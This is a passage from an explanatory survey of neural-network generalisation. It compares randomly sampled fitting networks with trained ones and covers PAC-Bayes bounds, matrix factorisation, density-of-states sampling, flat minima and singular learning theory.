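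They also prove a version for continuous weights, but only for networks with one hidden layer and a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. This proof also requires the data to stay a minimum angle away from the boundaries where the input to one of the teacher's units changes sign. In their experiments with ordinary Gaussian data, this angle was so small that the bound was no better than the one for weights with a limited number of values.

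Nobody knows whether practical tasks have a small enough teacher. Buzaglo and colleagues used ImageNet results to estimate how small it would need to be. To account for the 30% error of a ResNet-18, which has about 12 million weights, the teacher could have at most about 241,000 weights. To account for the 25% error of the larger ResNet-50, it could have at most about 159,000. These figures are rough, because the theorem is about two classes and ImageNet has 1,000. Nobody has found teachers of this size, but that isn't strong evidence that there are none, because gradient descent often fails to find good solutions in small networks even when they exist.

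The bound guarantees only that a typical network's error is small once there are enough examples. It doesn't show that a typical network is as good as a trained one. With that many examples, gradient descent could produce bad networks only by favouring a tiny part of the version space. It did so with the artificial examples in the MNIST experiment, but developers don't normally add such examples.

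### When some labels are wrong

A small teacher can't fit the training data if some labels are wrong. The typical solution must then memorise the wrong labels, which might make it less accurate on other inputs. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) shows that this loss of accuracy is limited in threshold networks whose weights are all 0 or 1 and whose units each have a scale of −1, 0 or 1.

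Suppose that each label is flipped with probability r, independently of the input. As the amount of data grows, a random fitting network has an expected error close to

2r(1 − r),

when the test labels are just as noisy. With 10% noise this is 18%, compared with 10% for the teacher. Measured against the correct labels, the network errs on 10% of new inputs. It therefore behaves as if it had copied the teacher and then flipped answers at the same rate as the noise in its training data. A test answer counts as wrong when either the network or the test label contains a flip but not both, which happens with probability 2r(1 − r).

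Harel and colleagues prove this by constructing a network that fits the noisy data. One part computes the teacher's answer, and another outputs 1 for the training examples with flipped labels. Two more layers combine these outputs, reversing the teacher's answer wherever the second part outputs 1. Listing which of N labels were flipped takes about N × H(r) bits, where H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r). They show that a threshold network can store this list in only slightly more bits than this.

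For 10,000 examples and 10% noise, the list takes about 4,690 bits. Ignoring the smaller number of bits needed for the teacher and the surplus units, random weights therefore fit the data with probability at least about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹⁰. The PAC-Bayes bound then limits the error to at most 1 − 2^(−H(r)), or about 28%. Harel and colleagues prove the same limit by a related argument, and it holds even if the noise depends on the input, whereas the tighter limit of 18% requires the noise to be independent of it.

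The same two results hold for the smallest network that fits the data. So in this setting, a fitting network drawn at random does about as well as the smallest one, even if the random one has far more weights than there are examples.

Harel and colleagues make demanding assumptions. The networks need at least 16 layers, and their width must grow faster than the number of examples to the power 3/4, while the number of units stays small compared with the number of examples. Inputs are strings of bits and must rarely repeat. The number of examples must also grow faster than the fourth power of the number of units in the teacher. Chen and El Alaoui estimate that this is roughly the square of the teacher's number of weights, much more data than in their own setting. This difference in data would explain why Harel and colleagues find that typical solutions are good while Chen and El Alaoui find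 that they are poor.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Unlike these results, a 2025 proof by Alexander and colleagues shows that guess and check fails where gradient descent succeeds for a model with several layers. The model is matrix factorisation, where gradient descent from small initial weights tends to find low-rank matrices. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. They score the result only on measurements independent of those in the training data, so fit to the training data does not count towards the score.

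Their theorem on width assumes that the random weights shrink in the standard way as the layers get wider, which keeps the size of the output stable. It also assumes an antisymmetric activation function, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Linear and tanh units have this property, but ReLUs don't. With the number of layers and the limit on training error fixed, as the width grows, the chance that a random fitting solution generalises well approaches the chance that a network drawn at random without using the data does. With Gaussian weights, the difference between these chances shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

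The earlier table, with 1 and 2 in its first row and 2 and a missing entry in its second, shows why. If the table is the product of two random matrices, each entry is a sum in which the number of terms equals the width. By the central limit theorem, the entries become independent Gaussian numbers as the width grows, so the three known entries provide no information about the fourth. Guess and check therefore fills the gap with a random number centred on zero, while the rank-one answer is 4.

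For comparison, they cite a theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, which guarantees that gradient descent on products of two matrices reaches a small error at any width, with a probability that approaches one as the width grows. The measurements must have the *restricted isometry property*, which means that they roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Measurements that reveal single entries of a table don't have this property, because they are all zero for a matrix whose only nonzero entry is hidden.

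The comparison isn't entirely like for like, because the gradient descent theorem requires the variance of the starting weights to shrink at least as fast as the width to the power −13.5, while the guess and check theorem keeps the underlying variance fixed. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the smaller starting weights. Alexander and colleagues also note that their main theorem doesn't rule out good generalisation if the limit on training error becomes stricter as the network gets wider.

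Adding layers has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, because its strongest row-and-column pattern outgrows the others. If each layer made the strongest pattern 20% stronger relative to the second strongest, the ratio between them would grow about 9,000-fold over 50 layers. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for a fixed width, the chance that guess and check generalises badly shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of layers.

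This theorem assumes linear units, measurements with the restricted isometry property and a target matrix of rank one and size one. It also rescales the random weights so that their product has size one. Under these conditions, almost every draw is close to rank one even before the data are considered. Two clearly different matrices of rank one can't produce nearly the same measurements, so a draw that fits must be close to the target. Success therefore depends on the target matching the prior. A deep product would have no such advantage if the target had several equally strong patterns.

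Experiments on 5-by-5 matrices with 15 measurements supported both theorems. In products of two matrices, guess and check got worse as the width increased, until it was no better than ignoring the data. At a width of five, it improved as the number of layers increased to ten, and its results approached those of gradient descent. The same trends appeared with leaky ReLUs, which neither theorem covers. With ordinary ReLUs, which set many matrix entries to zero, finding a fit by guessing took too long.

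The bound of Buzaglo and colleagues also weakens as networks get wider. Widening the student's hidden layers from 1,000 to 100,000 units increases the number of examples in the earlier calculation from about 142,000 to about 11 million. A theorem in which the width grows without limit while the data stay fixed therefore doesn't contradict theirs.

The theorem on width is harder to reconcile with the results of Mingard and colleagues, whose infinitely wide networks had an error of only 1.61% on handwritten digits. The difference probably comes from the inputs. Each column of the matrix in the theorem is a network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and any two such inputs are at right angles. An infinitely wide random network with antisymmetric units and no added constants gives independent outputs for such inputs. Images of digits share many pixels, so an infinitely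 wide random network tends to give similar images similar outputs, and the training labels then provide information about new images.

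## Drawing networks at random until one fits, 2022 to 2026

Guess and check becomes practical for ordinary image classifiers when the training set is tiny. If random networks chose between two labels for each image by coin flip, about one network in 65,536 would fit 16 images. A computer can draw that many small networks quickly. Researchers can compare the ones that fit with trained networks without approximating the networks as infinitely wide, as Mingard and colleagues had to do for 10,000 images.

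In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023, first appeared in 2022), Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew every weight of a network uniformly between −1 and 1, repeating the draw until the network got all its training examples right. On small training sets, these random networks had about the same test accuracy as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. The team proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that the apparent preference for good solutions may come from differences in volume, "with good hypothesis classes occupying larger volumes" (quoted in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, 2025).

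Before the idea had a name, the physicists of the late 1980s had calculated how much of the volume of networks that fit the training data belongs to those that generalise well or badly, and Huang and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that solutions that generalise badly might fill less of weight space. Two of Chiang's co-authors, Geiping and Goldblum, had also worked on the experiment that removed the noise from stochastic gradient descent, and guess and check removes the gradient as well.

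Theisen and colleagues had already used artificial examples to produce classifiers that fit their training data but fail on new images. A toy example in the conference slides for *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023) uses an altered loss to produce small networks that fit 11 training examples but fail on five test examples. Guess and check can show how much of the weight space such networks occupy.

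Chiang and colleagues also tried Pattern Search, which adjusts weights without computing gradients, and again found test accuracy comparable to gradient descent's. This shows that gradients aren't necessary, but it is weaker evidence for the volume hypothesis. A search that keeps whatever lowers the loss can be biased towards some solutions, so the network it finds isn't a random draw from the version space.

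### The starting weights

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein disputed the main result. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, to tell handwritten 0s from 7s with 16 training images. For each set of starting weights, they collected 2,000 trained networks and 2,000 random ones, all of which fit the training images perfectly.

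With weights drawn between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, the trained networks averaged 83.6% on new images and the random ones 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights in layers with more inputs, the trained networks averaged 96.3%. The random networks stayed at about the same level, because the scale of the weights doesn't affect the results of guess and check in ReLU networks like these.

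Large starting weights had made training stop early. In a network with five layers, making every weight five times larger makes the outputs 5⁵ = 3,125 times larger. Once such a network classifies an example correctly, its output is usually so large that the loss and its gradient almost vanish, so the weights stop changing while the boundary between the classes is still close to some training images. The original comparison was therefore between random networks and networks that had barely trained.

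Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess and check had accepted, using the standard scale. These networks made no training errors, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The final networks were much like those trained from an ordinary random start. If most networks in the version space were as good as the trained ones, gradient descent would have improved a random member only slightly.

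### Margins in wide and deep networks

Chiang and colleagues had also compared trained and random networks with similar losses. Because the raw loss depends on the scale of the weights, they divided each network's output by the product of its layers' sizes, where a layer's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

Peleg and Hein preferred to divide the output by its Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of the output as the input changes. Suppose the output is 6 for some image, the boundary lies where the output is 0, and the output never changes by more than 2 per unit of distance. The image must then move at least 3 units before its label changes. This ratio has a geometric meaning that the loss lacks, because it is a lower limit on the distance to the boundary.

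Finding the steepest slope over all possible inputs is hard, so they used the steepest slope at any training or test image. This can underestimate the true slope, so the lower limit is only an estimate. The earlier measure overestimates it, often by more in wide networks. A layer that copies 100 inputs unchanged has a slope of 1, but the square root of its summed squared weights is 10. For three such layers, the earlier measure gives a divisor of 1,000 for the output, when the correct divisor is 1.

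Chiang and colleagues had compared random networks with the same normalised loss and reported that wider ones generalise better. With the slope-based measure, accuracy at a given normalised loss instead falls as width increases. Peleg and Hein therefore relied on the average accuracy of all the networks that fit, which needs no normalisation.

By that standard, width made little difference to random networks. Peleg and Hein tested LeNets, fully connected networks and small residual networks on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 32 training images. Widening the networks trained by gradient descent improved their accuracy and enlarged their margins. Among random networks, width hardly changed the accuracy of those that fit the data or the chance of fitting it, so the benefit of width came from gradient descent.

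Even the narrowest networks generalised well when Peleg and Hein trained them on 400 images, so they could represent good solutions. With only a few images, gradient descent did not find weights that generalised as well. At least on these tasks, width seems to help gradient descent select a good solution and may not be needed to represent one.

With more layers, random networks fit the data less often and generalised worse when they did fit, while trained networks got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture because the two methods changed together. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and they suspect that random deep networks would do well with enough data. They could not test this because guess and check takes exponentially more computation as examples are added.

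### Measuring volumes that guessing can't reach

There are 10³⁰ ways to label thirty images with ten classes. To study training sets this large or larger, researchers have used an algorithm that Fugao Wang and David Landau published in 2001 for physical systems. It estimates the volume of extremely rare regions without relying on random draws to land in them.

Pakman and colleagues applied the algorithm to networks whose weights are all −1 or 1. They wanted g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Someone who knew g could design a random walk that visits each setting with probability proportional to 1/g. Such a walk spends equal time at every combination of accuracies, however rare. Since g is unknown, the algorithm estimates it during the walk:

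1. Set every g(A, Q) to 1, and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and measure the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, restore the old weights.
4. Multiply g by f at the current combination of accuracies and record a visit there.
5. Once the visits are spread evenly (for example, when every combination has at least 80% of the average number), clear the record, replace f with its square root and continue. Stop when f is almost 1.

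For example, suppose 1,000 settings share one combination of accuracies and a single setting has another. If the algorithm accepted every change, the walk would spend 99.9% of its time in the larger group. But each visit raises the estimate of g for that group, so the algorithm rejects more and more moves into it. The visits even out when the estimate for the larger group is 1,000 times the estimate for the single setting, which is the true ratio. Reducing f makes later corrections smaller.

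Among settings with perfect training accuracy, g peaks at the test accuracy of the typical solution. *Density of States in Neural Networks* had used the same algorithm, but only to measure how many settings give each training loss, which does not show how well those settings generalise.

### Physicists find better networks than training does

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had also measured test accuracy, in networks with continuous weights. In physics, entropy is the logarithm of a volume like this one. The networks had to assign points to one of two interleaved spiral arms, with 20 training points from each arm. They had three or four hidden layers of six or eight ReLU units.

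At the same training loss, typical networks scored between 83% and 87% on new points, while networks trained with Adam averaged between 71% and 78%. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 2,000 narrowed the gap for all four architectures, from 11 or 12 points to between 9 and 11. Longer or better-tuned training might therefore have removed some of the difference, the concern Peleg and Hein raised about Chiang and colleagues' experiment.

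Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, applied the approach to other tasks. They replaced the random flips with molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms. They treated the weights as the atoms' positions and the training loss as their energy, so the gradient of the loss acts as a force. The simulation can use gradients to move efficiently and still measure volume, because the algorithm corrects for how often it visits each region.

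They studied four classification and regression tasks, with between 40 and 2,500 training examples. In most cases, typical networks with a low training loss did at least as well as trained networks. On 250 MNIST images, with a network of 362 adjustable numbers, the typical accuracy was about 76%, compared with 68% for stochastic gradient descent. In one task, the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), the version published in npj Artificial Intelligence, describes the advantage as larger in narrower networks.

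These typical networks differ slightly from the ones guess and check returns when it requires only a perfect fit. In Zhang's experiment, every weight had to stay within fixed limits. With limited weights, a network can reach a very low loss only if its outputs are well on the right side of the decision boundary for almost every training example, so choosing networks by their loss favours large margins. Yang and colleagues also measured volume at a given training loss. A random network that barely classifies every example correctly may generalise considerably worse than one with a low loss, so some of the improvement over Peleg and Hein's random networks may come from requiring a low loss.

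The same group found a larger advantage in cases of *grokking*, where a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to a liquid that cools too quickly and sets as glass. Gradient descent reaches a low training loss so fast that the weights get stuck among solutions that generalise badly, although better solutions occupy more volume.

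Typical and trained networks can also differ when their test scores are equal. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two small transformers that answered every test question on addition modulo 67 correctly, one from the sampling method and one from AdamW, a variant of Adam. The researchers then trained both to memorise 500 random examples written in new symbols, while continuing to train them on the original examples. Accuracy on the original test fell to about 95% for the sampled network and about 75% for the AdamW network.

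The sampled network's weight matrices had a much higher effective rank than those of the network trained with AdamW. Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix's strength is spread over its singular values. In one attention matrix, it was 96.8 for the sampled network and 2.2 for the AdamW network. The AdamW network's low rank resembles the low-rank preference in matrix factorisation, but here the lower-rank network was more fragile. The researchers repeated the memorisation step ten times but used only one starting network of each kind, and they didn't isolate rank as the cause of the difference in fragility.

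### From 30 examples to 600

Pakman and colleagues tried to explain why Peleg and Hein found a clear advantage for training while Yang and colleagues often found the opposite. They suspected that the difference came from the amount of data. Their experiments used 30, 300 and 600 training images, divided equally among the ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. They tested three convolutional networks: a base model with about 76,000 weights, a slightly deeper one, and one with about twice as many weights.

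The calculations were slow even at this scale. Pakman and colleagues split the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each and occasionally swapped networks between walks. They considered only networks that made at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell within a ten-point range around the peak. The longest run still took 645 hours, or about 27 days.

For comparison, they trained binary networks with a method in which gradient descent adjusts continuous copies of the weights. The table gives the test accuracy of the typical solution, then that of full-batch gradient descent, with the difference in brackets.

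| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% (30.2) | 66.6% / 83.2% (16.6) | 75.0% / 88.5% (13.5) |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% (25.7) | 70.5% / 78.8% (8.3) | 72.9% / 85.5% (12.6) |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% (28.6) | 68.7% / 84.1% (15.4) | 77.1% / 89.0% (11.9) |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% (27.1) | 62.1% / 76.5% (14.4) | 67.3% / 76.4% (9.1) |
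| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% (21.2) | 61.5% / 72.8% (11.3) | 65.6% / 71.0% (5.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% (27.8) | 62.0% / 77.5% (15.5) | 68.1% / 79.6% (11.5) |

Every gap is much smaller at 600 examples than at 30, but the decline isn't always steady. For the deeper network on MNIST, the gap rises from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. Pakman and colleagues also trained each network in small batches, and in three of those six cases the gap rises over the same range by about a point or less. All these increases are within the variation between training runs, so they don't establish that the trend reverses.

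Gradient descent still leads by 5 to 14 points at 600 examples. On MNIST, the base model's typical randomly drawn solution scores 75.0% with 600 examples, while gradient descent reaches 83.2% with only 300. The size of the lead also depends on which training method is used for comparison. Training the base model with small batches gave only 81.7% at 600 examples, which would halve the gap without any improvement in the random draws.

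The trend also looks more uniform when the gap is measured in percentage points than when it is measured as a ratio of error rates. With 30 examples from MNIST, the base model's typical solution makes 1.7 times as many errors as the network trained by gradient descent. With 600, it makes 2.2 times as many, because the trained network's error rate falls by a larger proportion. The ratio also rises for the other two networks on MNIST, but it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The results therefore support a shrinking difference in accuracy, but not a consistent fall in the ratio.

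Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase. The second conclusion fits a result from Mingard and colleagues, who estimated that with 10,000 images the typical solution was slightly better than the trained networks. But their estimate came from infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein doubt that it applies to practical ones.

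The amount of data can't fully explain why the earlier experiments disagreed. In Pakman and colleagues' tests, gradient descent beat random draws by up to 16.6 points with 300 images. Yang and colleagues' MNIST task had even fewer images, 250, yet random draws led by about 8 points.

Network size is a more promising explanation for that reversal. The smaller network had about 0.7 training examples per adjustable number, compared with about 0.004 for the base model. Peleg and Hein found that gradient descent has the least advantage in narrow networks, which is where Yang and colleagues found that random draws have the most. Both findings would follow if gradient descent, unlike random draws, needs spare width to find good solutions. But the experiments also differed in whether they required a low loss or just a perfect fit, and in whether the weights were continuous. None varied all these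 factors separately.

Results on how width and depth affect the typical solution also disagree. In Peleg and Hein's tests, width had almost no effect and depth was harmful. Zhang found that depth helped and width was harmful, in line with the later theorems on matrix factorisation. Pakman and colleagues found that width helped, but by at most 2.4 points and not on Fashion-MNIST with 300 examples. Their results for depth are mixed. They suggest that the effects depend on the networks and datasets, and no general rule fits all four sets of results.

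The binary weights are another reason for caution. The proof by Buzaglo and colleagues relies on weights of zero to switch off surplus units. A network whose weights are all −1 or 1 can't do this, so its typical solution may be worse than that of an ordinary network of the same size. Pakman and colleagues say their experiments are meant to isolate geometric effects, not to model large-scale training.

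### Volume and simplicity

Pakman and colleagues also question whether the volume hypothesis explains anything, because they regard it as a consequence of simplicity bias. Networks with random weights are more likely to compute simple functions, so if the intended function is simple, functions that agree with it will tend to fill much of the version space. Pakman and colleagues call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation, because whether a network generalises well depends on inputs outside the training set. They see simplicity bias, by contrast, as a property of only the architecture and the distribution of weights.

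They are right that the hypothesis is incomplete without an evaluation measure. But naming the inputs and the error rule easily fixes this, and every experiment above does so. Simplicity bias also needs an evaluation measure before it can predict test accuracy.

Once an evaluation measure is fixed, the hypothesis can be false, so it is no longer a tautology. Peleg and Hein's random networks averaged about 83% where gradient descent reached 96%, so networks as good as the trained ones were a small part of the version space. The argument becomes circular only if someone cites the large volume of good solutions as the reason a random draw is usually good, since these are two descriptions of the same fact. An explanation has to account for why the volume is distributed that way.

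Simplicity bias is one such explanation, but it doesn't by itself imply the volume hypothesis. The small networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues had a strong bias towards simple functions and still failed on targets chosen at random. A prior could also favour good solutions for reasons that have little to do with general simplicity, such as a convolutional network's suitability for the structure of images.

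The new measurements also leave open whether simplicity is the cause. Pakman and colleagues found that the density of fitting networks peaks more sharply around one test accuracy as the training set grows, which they interpret as probability concentrating on simpler functions. But the physicists' formula of 1990 predicts a sharper peak for many priors. Its factor of gᵐ, for m examples and accuracy g, adds −m/g² to the curvature of the log density, and this term grows in magnitude with m whether the favoured functions are simple or complicated. To attribute the sharpening to simplicity, researchers would have to measure the complexity of the functions these networks compute, as Mingard and colleagues did for networks with seven binary inputs.

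## The volume around a trained network, 1997 to 2026

Measuring the volume of all the networks that fit a training set can take weeks, even for a small architecture. Measuring how far one trained network's weights can move before its behaviour changes takes much less computation. Several theories connect the size of this neighbourhood to how well the network generalises.

### Flat minima

In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. At a sharp minimum, small changes to the weights raise the error quickly.

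Their argument for flatness is based on description length. Suppose every weight lies between −1 and 1. At a flat minimum, where each weight can move by 0.25 in either direction without affecting the outputs, 2 bits are enough to specify a weight, because four intervals of width 0.5 cover the range. At a sharp minimum, where each weight can move by only 0.001, specifying one takes about 10 bits. A network with 1,000 weights would then need 2,000 bits at the flat minimum and about 10,000 at the sharp one. These bit counts also correspond to probabilities, since weights drawn uniformly from the range would land in the flat region with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ and in the sharp one with probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

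Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed a training method that lowers both a network's error and the precision its weights need. They tested it on 200 data points, with noise that made an error below 9.27% impossible. Ten networks trained in the usual way averaged 1.2 percentage points above this minimum, and ten trained with the new method averaged less than 0.1 points above it. But the new method also switched off all but one of the 20 hidden units, so the gain may have come from the smaller network.

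*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the flatness of a minimum can change while the network's function stays the same. For example, suppose a network has a single ReLU unit and outputs w₂ × max(0, w₁x), and its one training example has input 1 and target 1. The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function. Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the output from 1 to 1.1 with the first pair and from 1 to 2 with the second. The largest curvature of the squared error is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. Rescaling the layers of a larger ReLU network in the same way can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp.

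Measuring the volume of the whole connected region doesn't help. In the example, the weights with w₁w₂ close to 1 form an endless strip that keeps narrowing but has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues proved that the region's volume is also infinite in ReLU networks generally, so by this definition all minima are equally flat.

One remedy, from *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), is to multiply the curvature by the squared size of the weights. For w₁, this gives 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The objection applies only when researchers judge a function from the neighbourhood of one copy. It doesn't apply to P(f), the chance that random weights compute a function f, because P(f) includes all the rescaled copies.

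### How fast the volume shrinks

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed in the 2000s, uses a quantity that this kind of rescaling can't change. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss exceeds the solution's own loss by less than ε. For small ε, and ignoring a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^c.

The exponent c is the *learning coefficient*, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines separately for each solution. Halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^c, so specifying a solution twice as close to the best loss takes c more bits.

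With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², V(ε) is the area of a disc, πε, so c is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so c is 1/2. Each direction in which the loss grows quadratically adds 1/2 to c, and a direction that doesn't change the loss adds nothing. In the ReLU example, the region is a strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Its width is proportional to √ε near every point on the curve, so c is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

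If all d weights matter in this way, c is d/2. Neural networks can have a much smaller c, because many changes to their weights have no effect. For example, if a ReLU unit always outputs zero, its outgoing weights can take any value. The theory is called singular because it covers models whose weights can move in some directions without effect, including points where several valleys of equal loss cross.

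To see how c affects learning, consider a Bayesian learner that multiplies the prior probability of each weight setting by e^(−n × loss) after n examples. Near a solution with loss L, most of the probability that remains belongs to weights whose loss is within about 1/n of L. Their volume is proportional to (1/n)^c, or e^(−c log n). The region's total probability is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−F), where

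F = nL + c log n.

F is the *free energy*, and the learner gives the most weight to the region where it is lowest. Watanabe's theorem also includes smaller terms, which grow no faster than log log n. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes the formula as a generalisation of the Bayesian information criterion, an older rule for comparing models. That criterion corresponds to c = d/2.

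Suppose solution A has L = 0 and c = 50, while solution B has L = 0.01 and c = 20:

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 345 | 148 | B |
| 10,000 | 461 | 284 | B |
| 31,000 | 517 | 517 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 576 | 1,230 | A |

B is less accurate than A, but it is more probable until there are about 31,000 examples. The switch to A is abrupt. At 30,500 examples B is over 100 times more probable than A, and at 31,500 A is about 70 times more probable than B. The initial sizes of the two regions make little difference, because they add only a constant to F. If B's region started a million times larger, the switch would come only about 1,500 examples later.

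If both solutions have the same loss on the training distribution, the loss terms cancel and the odds in favour of B grow like n³⁰ as more data is drawn from that distribution. *Patterning* (2026) gives the general formula for these odds. If A is the intended solution and B differs from it only on inputs that never occur in training, more training data makes the learner more confident in the wrong solution.

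In the oatmeal example, by contrast, more servings of the six familiar bowls did not change the odds between NN and TT, because both hypotheses fit them exactly. With continuous weights and a smoothly varying loss, most of the weights around A and B are slightly wrong, and further examples keep reducing their probability. A loses volume faster than B because A's learning coefficient is larger.

All of this describes a Bayesian learner. In the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland, who has written several introductions to the theory, presents Bayesian learning as an idealised model of training. In an earlier post, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland wrote that the biggest source of doubt was the unclear relation between Bayesian inference and stochastic gradient descent.

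### The chance of drawing a trained language model

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose estimated the probability that randomly drawn initial weights would land near a particular trained network. They counted a draw as near if the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between its predicted probabilities and the trained network's was less than 0.01. Measuring this region by its probability under the initialisation distribution, rather than by its ordinary volume, also ensures that the result is finite.

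The method starts at the trained weights, picks a random direction, and searches for the distance r at which the predictions differ too much from the trained network's. It repeats this for many directions and combines the distances into a volume. With N weights, each direction contributes in proportion to rᴺ, before any adjustment for the initialisation distribution. If N is a million, a direction whose r is 1% larger contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. A few directions with very large r therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them.

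Scherlis and Belrose sampled flatter directions more often and corrected for this choice. They found these directions using the Adam optimiser's existing records of how large each weight's gradients have been. The corrected estimates were much larger. The method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, so the larger estimates were also more accurate, but nobody knows how far below the true value they still are.

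For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability was one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that software commonly uses to store one. Either the estimate is still much too small or the initialisation distribution is a very inefficient code for trained weights.

The volume around Pythia 31M dropped rapidly at the start of training and then declined smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose expected a decline because a network that has learned more should take more bits to describe.

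They also compared two networks with about 3.4 million weights each, trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images while it still fit the training data. At the end of training, the poisoned network generalised worse and had a smaller volume. Its volume was smaller even when they measured it using only training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

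For about the first 30,000 training steps, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the poisoning slowed its learning at first, and that its volume fell below the other network's once it began to overfit. A large volume can therefore mean either that a network has found a simple solution or that it has learned very little. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare networks that fit the training data equally well.

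As the tolerance became smaller, the volume shrank about as fast as it would if every weight mattered, with an exponent of N/2. The measurements therefore don't show the flexibility emphasised in singular learning theory. Researchers who estimate learning coefficients from the training loss usually find values below N/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest two possible reasons: keeping the same predictions is a stricter requirement than keeping the same loss, and the initialisation distribution limits how much the flat directions can contribute.

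### Good solutions that fill little volume

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, asked why training on a small dataset doesn't produce the better networks that training on a large one does. The better networks also fit the small dataset, so they belong to its version space. The table gives test accuracies for networks trained on all the data and on 0.1% of it, which is 60 images for MNIST:

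| Data and network | All training data | 0.1% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 97.7% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 88.2% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 52.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 75.5% | 23.0% |

For each network, Fan and colleagues measured the surrounding volume in which the loss on the small dataset stayed below 0.1. In all these image tasks, the networks trained only on the small dataset had much larger volumes than those trained on more data, so the flattest solutions generalised worst.

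This resembles the choice between A and B. With few examples, training finds the less accurate solution because it fills more volume. More examples raise that solution's loss and shrink its region until a better solution has the largest one. For fully connected networks on MNIST, the radius of the region around the trained network was proportional to the number of examples raised to the power −0.18. Ten times as much data would therefore shorten the radius by about a third. In a network with 1,000 weights, that would reduce the volume by a factor of about 10¹⁸⁴.

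Most sharp solutions are bad, so training deliberately for sharpness would not help. Adding wrongly labelled images to the training set reduced the volume more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. On a fixed dataset, flatter networks tended to do better. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to lower the highest loss among parameter settings near its own, increased both volume and accuracy. But with 60 MNIST images, it raised the fully connected network's accuracy only from 67.5% to 67.8%, while training on all 60,000 images raised it by 30 points.

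Fan and colleagues found exceptions in two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and doing arithmetic modulo 97. When the training set was large enough, the trained networks sometimes had smaller volumes than those trained on even more data. The differences were about as large as those between repeated runs. The researchers suggest that many small regions could together fill more space than one large region. This is plausible, but it means that measuring the volume around individual networks cannot confirm or refute the volume hypothesis, which is about the total volume.

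The same distinction matters for grokking. Fan and colleagues extended training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 epochs. Training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose sharply, but the volume around the network shrank steadily. The study that compared grokking to glass found the opposite, but it counted all networks with a given training loss rather than only those around one trained network. Both findings could be correct if the solutions that generalise occupy many small regions.

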